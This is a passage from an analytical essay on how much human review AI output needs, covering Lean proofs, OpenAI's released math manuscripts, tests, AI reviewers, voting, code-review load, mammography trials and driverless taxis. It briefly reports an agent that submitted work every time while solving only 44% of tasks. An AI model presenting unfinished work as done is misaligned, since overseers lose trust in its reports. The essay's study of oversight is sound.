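In the sum for one task, V becomes the time it takes to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. That time is the same whether 90% or 1% of the model's proofs are wrong. The defects that escape are faulty statements, and these don't become rarer as the model gets better at proving things. Google DeepMind's library of formally stated open problems, described in Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, relies on careful human review to catch them. The project also plans to run AlphaProof, DeepMind's proving system, on the statements from time to time, since a very short proof of a famous open problem would probably mean that the problem was stated wrongly.

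The formal proof may also differ from the one people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Readers can rely on the code to know whether the result is true, once they have checked how it states the theorem, but they still have to check the paper if they want to build on its argument.

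### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Experts need to read the rest, because the model's confidence can't replace their checking. In February, OpenAI had published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. After hearing from experts, it thought at least five were likely correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

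A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, which also broke a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but that isn't an error rate, because some of the revisions only corrected citations or clarified assumptions and nobody knows how many errors remain.

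The unformalised results are probably less reliable than the average, because nobody can write a valid Lean proof of a false theorem. Suppose that 90% of all the results are right and that every Lean statement matches the intended theorem. The formalised 42% are then all right, so the wrong 10% all fall among the other 58%, and about 17% of the unformalised results are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is most worried about this group. He expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

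The number of failed attempts also matters, because a check that rarely passes a wrong result can still let through many errors if most attempts are wrong. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If the model correctly solved 372 of them, and an informal check wrongly passed 1% of the other 3,628 attempts, about 36 false results would get through, making up about 9% of everything that passed.

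Experts need more time when a manuscript is badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Lean doesn't help with this, since it accepts proofs even when they are unreadable.

### Test suites

Programmers seldom prove that their software is correct. They run tests, which compare what the program does with what it should do in chosen cases. Suppose the tests catch a share t of faulty outputs and never reject a correct one, and the agent keeps trying until its work passes. If each attempt has the same chance of being faulty, the error rate of the work that reaches a reviewer is

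$$q' = \frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}.$$

With an error rate of 10% and tests that catch 90% of faulty outputs, q′ is 1.1%. If the analyst had such tests for her briefs, and the remaining defects were no harder to find, her best review time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 1.3. Under the logarithmic law, the tests would save her almost as much time as an agent that made a tenth as many errors. But the defects that the tests miss are the ones nobody wrote a test for, so she may well need longer to find each of them.

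AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The port covered 535,496 lines. At 500 lines an hour, an assumed but reasonable speed, reading them all once would take about 1,070 hours. The engineer can't have reviewed the port line by line in 11 days, so most of the checking had to be automatic.

Porting a program suits this approach unusually well, because the new program's output can be compared with the old one's on any input. A new feature has no such reference, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct and write tests for it, which moves some of the work from reviewing to specifying.

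Submitting work also doesn't mean an agent got it right. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks, according to an outside check.

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. In 2025, METR compared automatic and human grading of an AI agent's code on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge into the project. The faults included missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. METR estimated that the passing code needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. In a later METR study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Both studies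 used models from 2025 or earlier.

If repairing each draft that passes takes a third of the unaided time, H, the agent can make the developer at most three times as fast, even if she spends no time on review. More tests of the same kind wouldn't raise that limit. A program can easily fix some of the faults, such as bad formatting, but deciding whether code will be easy to maintain still takes judgment.

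### A second model as reviewer

Where nobody has written tests, a firm can have an AI model check the work. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this: having a model revise its own answer, having a stronger model criticise it, taking the majority of several answers, submitting the answers to a judge, and having models debate them. Checking a single output multiplied the computing cost by up to 53.2 and the time by up to 28.9.

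Even at those multiples, an automated check can cost less than a person's. A GPT-5 draft in GDPval costs less than a dollar, so a check that cost 53 times as much would still be cheaper than the expert's $86 review. It is harder to know how much the check will find. Ro and colleagues found that more expensive checks didn't always improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, because redundant checks produced conflicting judgments. On coding, mathematics and instruction-following tasks, most of the checks left well over half of the outputs unchanged.

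Since most outputs pass the check, their system starts the next step while the check is still running, and goes back only if the check changes the output substantially. This cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check to finish. The system also doesn't check every step. When Ro and colleagues planted faults in more than 100 workflows, faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most damage.

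In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of checking every step of a programming task. They gave 500 tasks to a coding agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.7. In most of their methods, the agent proposes several actions at a step and a model chooses one. The table shows the results, with costs relative to those of the agent working unchecked.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
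|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Agent chooses among three actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Small model chooses among three actions at every step | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Small trained model intervenes only at doubtful steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Agent chooses among three complete attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Perfect choice among three complete attempts | 82.2% | 3.00 |

When the agent checked itself at every step, it cost between 3.0 and 3.9 times as much as the baseline, depending on how the provider prices its model, and solved no more tasks. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same method cost 3.99 times as much and raised the success rate from 72.6% to 72.7%.

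The trained model did better by intervening at only 3.4% of steps, but its advantage is small. It solved about nine more tasks out of 500, and the baseline is uncertain by 1.4 percentage points. The cost figures also leave out the cost of running the small model. Choosing the right moment to check seems to matter more than checking often. In single runs, the agent solved 76.6% of the tasks when it was checked only as it was finishing, and 75.0% when it was checked every fifth step. That fits what Ro and colleagues found about faults in the last step.

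A model reviewer may also miss the same errors as the model that did the work. Suppose each reviewing model misses 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 9% and ten miss almost none. But if every model of that kind misses the same 20% of defects, and only the other misses are independent, two reviewers miss 21% and ten still miss 20%. Adding copies therefore helps much less than adding a reviewer that works differently, for example one that looks up each figure in the filings. As with calibration, finding an error that all the models share requires something outside them to compare against.

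### Trying again until something passes

At least one of the three complete attempts in the table succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks. If the attempts had failed independently, that figure would have been 98.5%, but the agent tended to fail on the same tasks each time. Having the agent choose among its own attempts added only 0.4 percentage points to its success rate, while a perfect choice would have added 6.7.

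Retrying works well when the check is perfect. With Lean, a failed proof wastes only computing time. Suppose instead that a check passes every correct output and a share b of the wrong ones, and that each attempt is correct with probability p. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p+(1-p)\,b},$$

however many attempts the agent makes. More attempts lead to more accepted outputs, but the accepted outputs don't become more reliable.

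When tasks differ in difficulty, they become less reliable. Suppose an agent is given 1,000 tasks. On 500 of them, each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, and it can never do the other 500. The check passes 5% of wrong outputs.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 38 | 13% |
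| 3 | 425 | 93 | 18% |
| 10 | 476 | 224 | 32% |
| 30 | 476 | 417 | 47% |

The agent soon finishes the tasks it can do. After that, any output accepted is a wrong one that the check missed. From the fifth attempt onwards, a newly accepted output is more likely to be wrong than right. A firm would do better to stop after three or four attempts and give the remaining tasks to a person.

Checking each part of an answer separately could also make the check more accurate. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on search questions whose answers had to meet several conditions. GPT-5-mini answered 49.5% of the questions in one benchmark correctly on a single attempt. Choosing its most common answer hardly helped, even with 16 attempts, because the right answer was often rarer than a plausible wrong one. Asking the model to score each answer as a whole helped at first, but the gains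 levelled off. When it looked for evidence on each condition separately, accuracy rose to 60.5% with four attempts and 70.0% with 16.

Scoring missing evidence as support for the answer lowered accuracy with four attempts to 50.5%. The method's advantage was smaller across four benchmarks, where it beat the best alternative by 1.1 percentage points with GPT-5-mini and 0.1 with Gemini-3-flash.

### Voting at every step

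Choosing the most common answer works much better when the model is usually right. In a 2025 experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had an AI model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, with 20 discs. They asked for each move separately and repeatedly, until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and every move chosen this way was correct.

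Suppose each vote is right with probability p, only one wrong answer competes, and the votes are independent. The right answer then reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

If p is above one half, each extra vote in the required lead divides the risk of a wrong move by the same factor, so the lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

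| Chance that a single vote is right | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | 21,000 |

If the model picks the right move only 50% of the time, voting doesn't help, however large a lead the winner needs. Below 50%, voting makes errors more likely. If the model prefers a wrong move 60% of the time, a single vote is right 40% of the time, but the right move has only a 4% chance of winning by eight votes. One such move among a million would probably ruin the whole run. If the wrong votes are split among several answers, the right answer can win with less than half of all votes, but it still has to be the most common.

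Most office work doesn't meet these conditions. In the puzzle, each move is a short answer that a program can compare exactly, and the researchers gave the model the strategy in advance. In office work, two drafts of a paragraph are seldom identical, and someone has to divide the job into steps before voting can start. If those steps are wrong, the result can be wrong even when every vote is right.

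### Reviewing only the doubtful outputs

People can also review only the outputs that an automatic check flags as doubtful and release the rest unread. The check may be a second model, a set of tests or the agent's own confidence.

Let f be the share flagged and u the error rate among the others. A review takes V minutes and finds a share s of defects, and each defect it finds saves c − R minutes. Compared with reviewing everything, this policy saves V minutes on each unflagged output but loses what those reviews would have caught. The average saving per output is therefore

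$$(1-f)\,\bigl[\,V - u\,s\,(c-R)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the agent has a 10% error rate on the analyst's brief and the check flags 30% of its briefs. Skipping the ten-minute review of the unflagged briefs gives a net saving if fewer than about 2.0% of them contain a defect.

| Share of faulty briefs that are flagged | Error rate among unflagged briefs | Minutes saved per brief | Briefs sent out with a defect |
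|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (flagged at random) | 10% | −28.7 | 7.4% |
| 70% | 4.3% | −8.3 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 1.9 | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.14% | 6.5 | 1.4% |

In every row, the analyst spends seven minutes less on review per brief, so her timesheet wouldn't show whether the flags were any good. The policy saves time overall only if the flags catch more than about 86% of the faulty briefs.

Flagging also makes the analyst's review time fall in two smaller steps as the agent improves, instead of one large one, and the first step comes much earlier. Suppose she either spends ten minutes reviewing a brief or skips it. Without flags, she should review every brief until the error rate falls to 2.0%, then stop. If the check flags 30% of the briefs whatever the error rate, including 90% of the faulty ones, she should review everything while the error rate is above 13.7%, only the flagged briefs between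 13.7% and 0.65%, and nothing below that.

The formula assumes that a review never makes correct work worse, but automatic reviewers sometimes do. On 202 programming tasks, one version of Zou and colleagues' small model raised the success rate from 68.5% to 72.3% by intervening at about 0.5% of steps. When it intervened at every step, the rate fell to 67.2%.

Relying on the agent's own confidence to flag briefs is risky, because the agent won't flag mistakes it doesn't recognise. Certifying that fewer than 2% of the unflagged briefs are wrong would take about 150 audits of those briefs, with no errors found. The analyst's ordinary reviews don't count towards that total, since she reads only the flagged briefs.

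## What has happened to human review as systems improved

A reviewer who spends less time on each output may still spend more time reviewing overall, because people give a better agent more to do. Catalini and colleagues argue more broadly that checking will hold back the whole economy as AI improves, and that firms will respond by releasing work nobody has checked.

### The case that review becomes the bottleneck

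Catalini and colleagues argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep pushing down the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on how fast people think and how long they must wait to learn whether a decision was right. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They suggest that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge them in seconds, whereas longer and riskier tasks can't be judged that quickly.

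In their scheme, problems arise with work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm can leave such work undone or release it unchecked. Competition favours releasing it, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the harm. The analyst who bears only a tenth of the downstream cost has the same reason to stop checking.

They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing routine work themselves, so a firm that gives its junior work to agents trains fewer future experts, and its senior staff write down what they know, which the firm uses to train the systems that replace them. They also doubt that having AI check AI helps much, because both can miss the same errors.

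All of this comes from a theoretical model that isn't calibrated to data, so a firm can't use it to predict how fast the gap will widen. For evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. An August 2026 update put the decline at 19%. It was concentrated where people use AI mainly to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where they use it mainly to support their own judgment. This is evidence that firms are employing fewer beginners in some jobs, but it will take years to find out whether they end up with fewer good reviewers.

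One reply is that the cost of checking each output can fall even if a reviewer's time stays expensive, because under the logarithmic law she needs fewer minutes per output as errors become rarer. Another is that some checks, such as a proof checker or a program that looks up figures in a filing, don't depend on human time or share the agent's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues accept part of this. They propose tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, practice on simulated cases to replace lost apprenticeships, and agents that fall back on safe behaviour when oversight fails. They also discuss a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually automates every task that growth depends on. If checking is one of those tasks, it stops being a bottleneck. These replies help little when nobody can tell for years whether the work was right.

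There is little direct evidence that experts lose their skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, found only one study of it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI that spots growths. The same 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. A similar decline in the analyst's ten-minute review, of about a fifth, would cut the share of defects it catches from 86% to 68%. At an error rate of 10%, the share of faulty briefs going out would then more than double, from 1.4% to 3.2%.

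### The arithmetic of total review

Total review time is the number of outputs multiplied by the average time spent reviewing each one. It rises whenever the number of outputs grows by a larger factor than the review time per output shrinks. If an office produces three times as many briefs and halves the time it spends reviewing each, its total review time rises by 50%.

Suppose that clients order ten times as many briefs each time the error rate falls tenfold, perhaps because briefs have become cheap. Suppose also that the analyst always spends the optimal time reviewing each brief under the logarithmic law.

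| Error rate | Briefs per month | Best review time (minutes) | Total review (hours per month) | Faulty briefs sent out per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33 | 17.8 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 12.3 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| 3% | 333 | 6.3 | 35.1 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 13.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Her total review time more than triples before it collapses. It peaks when the error rate is 2.7 times the checking break-even, or 2.3%. More generally, if volume grows in proportion to 1/qᵃ, total review peaks at

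$$q = q^\dagger e^{1/a}.$$

If orders only triple for each tenfold drop in the error rate, a is about a half and the peak comes earlier, at an error rate of around 6%. An office's total review hours can therefore rise for years even as each review gets shorter, and that trend is of little use in predicting what happens next.

The table assumes that the analyst can spare the extra hours. If she can't, her review time per brief has to fall as volume rises, even if the agent hasn't improved. A drop in review time per output may mean that errors have become rarer or that reviewers have run out of time, and the two look the same in a timesheet.

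### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

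By the end, each active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Total volume was 3.1 times as high, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The last column of the table combines the change in each share with the growth in volume.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After | Number compared with before |
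|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% | 3.1 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

The average pull request got less human review, but people reviewed many more pull requests in total. If each kind of review took as long as before, total reviewing time rose to between 1.7 and 2.4 times its old level. It may have risen more, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, or less, if people clicked "approve" faster. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled, as would be expected if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful reading.

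When people did read AI-written code, it wasn't quicker to review than human-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds.

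It is less clear whether thinner review did any damage. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. After an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become lenient, and none of these measures captures outages, undiscovered bugs or code that will be hard to maintain. The data rule out a sudden collapse in quality, although they don't show whether checking less was right or whether problems haven't surfaced yet.

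Human review declined over months across the company, but for some individual changes it ended in one step late in the period, when the company began sending them through AI review and approving them automatically. He and colleagues attribute the shift to demand for review outgrowing capacity. On that account, the company made the change because reviewers could not keep up, without a demonstrated error rate to support it. The company was also an unusually favourable place to adopt AI, with no limits on spending for tools, so other firms may see smaller increases in volume and less strain on reviewers.

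### Wider evidence from programming

The trend is less uniform in public code on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed pull requests at 224 organisations that work on AI. For pull requests with no trace of AI, the rate stayed at about 80% from early 2024 onwards. For those with traces of AI, it was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people seem to account for it. Among the heaviest users of agents, the rate was only about 50% even before coding agents arrived, and it then dropped below 30%.

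*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones got no review, and other AI agents did most of the reviewing. People who took part in reviews often gave the agent instructions instead of assessing the code, so a count of human comments can overstate how much independent checking takes place.

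AI reviewers also create work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. 25% use AI to choose which changes in a pull request to look at, and 13% use it to choose which pull requests to look at. The study found no sign that AI review had solved the problem of volume. Teams with more pull requests used more AI review, but interviews suggested they had adopted it because they were already struggling.

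If people have become the bottleneck, finished software should grow more slowly than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised coding activity by up to 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but total usage didn't grow.

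They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For example, if the standard economic formula with that elasticity gives AI and human effort equal weight, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. But the scarce human effort isn't necessarily review. Someone also has to decide what to build, and the flat usage figures suggest that a shortage of users may matter as much as a shortage of reviewers.

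### Stepping in and letting go

Users of a coding agent can approve its actions one at a time or let it run. In Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, new users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. This is only weak evidence that people check less because an agent makes fewer errors, since the rise tracks users' experience, and people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions probably had suitable work for it in the first place.

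Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times staff stepped in per session fell by about two-fifths, from 5.4 to 3.3. The number of interventions doesn't reflect the time staff spent reading the finished code.

Agents still often need human help with longer tasks. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own figures, people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents finished fewer than half of all such tasks without help. An intervention might be a one-line answer or an hour of repairs, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

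### From two radiologists to one

Breast screening offers much better evidence, because researchers reduced the human check in a randomised trial and then counted what the reduced check missed. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, and radiologists were told to look at the image before switching the marks on.

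The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group (about 1.15 per woman) and 109,692 in the double-reading group (about 2.07 per woman), a reduction of 44%. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and called back 2.1% of women for further tests with AI and 1.9% without.

The escaped defects here are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Counting them took two more years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, since the ratio of the two rates could lie anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand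 to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

The Swedish trial needed 100,000 women because missed cancers are rare, and its final comparison rests on about 175 interval cancers. It took nearly five years from the first screening to the final results, and it tested only one version of one system in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, finds that the accuracy of such systems varies so much between settings that a new screening programme should first test them on its own patients. Results from Denmark are similar to those of the Swedish trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when the Danish national programme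 introduced AI, reading work fell by 33.5% and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. But a before-and-after comparison can also pick up the effects of other improvements made at the same time.

A radiologist still read every mammogram, but about nine women in ten had one reading instead of two. The riskiest tenth kept two readers, so the total number of readings fell by 44% rather than by half. No one tested having radiologists spend half as long on each image. Doctors met to discuss doubtful cases about as often with AI (3.8% of cases) as without it (3.7%), according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

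The 44% saving applies only to reading screening mammograms, which takes up 9% of breast radiologists' work in Norway, as Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculate in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Replacing one of the two readers with AI on every mammogram would save about 3.3 working years a year across the country. Each woman called back for tests takes up an hour of a radiologist's time, compared with about a minute for a reading. By their figures, the saving would disappear if the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. At the Norwegian times per reading and per callback, the Swedish trial saved about 800 hours of reading and added only about 80 hours of follow-up.

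The remaining reader is also less independent than the two she replaces, because she can see the AI's assessment. When the AI is wrong, she may do worse than if she worked alone. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The researchers had filled the test with AI errors, so the effect in practice is probably smaller, and the Swedish trial suggests that AI helps readers find more cancers than it causes them to miss.

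A shortage of radiologists gave hospitals a reason to change, and evidence that the AI was reliable allowed them to do so. For now, rules limit how far hospitals can go. European guidelines still recommend double reading, and Hovda and colleagues interpret the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee medical decisions made by AI.

Elsewhere, regulators have allowed systems to work without a human check. Sánchez reports on a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage, with no specialist looking at the images afterwards. In a trial of 900 people, it met the American regulator's targets by detecting 87.2% of cases and clearing 90.7% of people without the disease. The trial needed far fewer participants than the Swedish study because eye damage is common among people with diabetes and the system only had to reach fixed levels of accuracy, whereas the Swedish researchers had to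 compare two small numbers of missed cancers.

### Taking the driver out of the taxi

A safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, so a self-driving taxi with one on board uses as much human time as an ordinary taxi. In the delegation formula, review time equals unaided time. Making the car more reliable saves no labour until the company removes the safety driver, which saves most of the labour at once.

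Human review can continue long after a system has improved, as California's records on self-driving cars show. Companies that test the cars there report how often the safety driver takes over. In Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in the first reporting period, which ended in November 2015. By 2020 they took over about once every 30,000 miles, roughly 24 times less often, but they were still watching the road. The measure is crude because companies have some discretion over which takeovers count and choose where to drive, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

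Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020. The same month, it published data on 6.1 million miles of driving in the area, all but 65,000 of them with a safety driver. The data included 47 collisions or lesser contacts, more than half of which happened only in simulations of what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Six million miles is about 2% of what Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths would require. Later evidence was much stronger. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 56.7 million miles without a driver, and the company's researchers estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. That is still only a fifth of the mileage needed to test the death rate.

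Regulation as well as reliability affected when driverless service began. Arizona required little in advance, so the decision in Phoenix was largely Waymo's. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering the service to the public. Its utilities commission didn't let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour until August 2023. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive, which accounts for some of the delay. Permission came in stages, each covering a whole company and a whole city.

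Driverless operation can end abruptly. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company stopped driverless service across the country. Its cars returned to public roads in 2024 with people at the wheel.

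Driverless cars still depend on remote workers, who each look after many cars. At both companies, a car could request advice from a remote worker when its software was unsure what to do. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars were getting such help 2% to 4% of the time in complicated city traffic, and that one remote assistant could handle 15 to 20 cars. That would cut the time people spend watching the road by about 95%. But the New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car, counting everyone who kept the fleet running, so removing the driver hadn't yet reduced the number of people needed. A remote worker can also help only if the car detects that it needs help. In the October accident, Cruise's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side impact.
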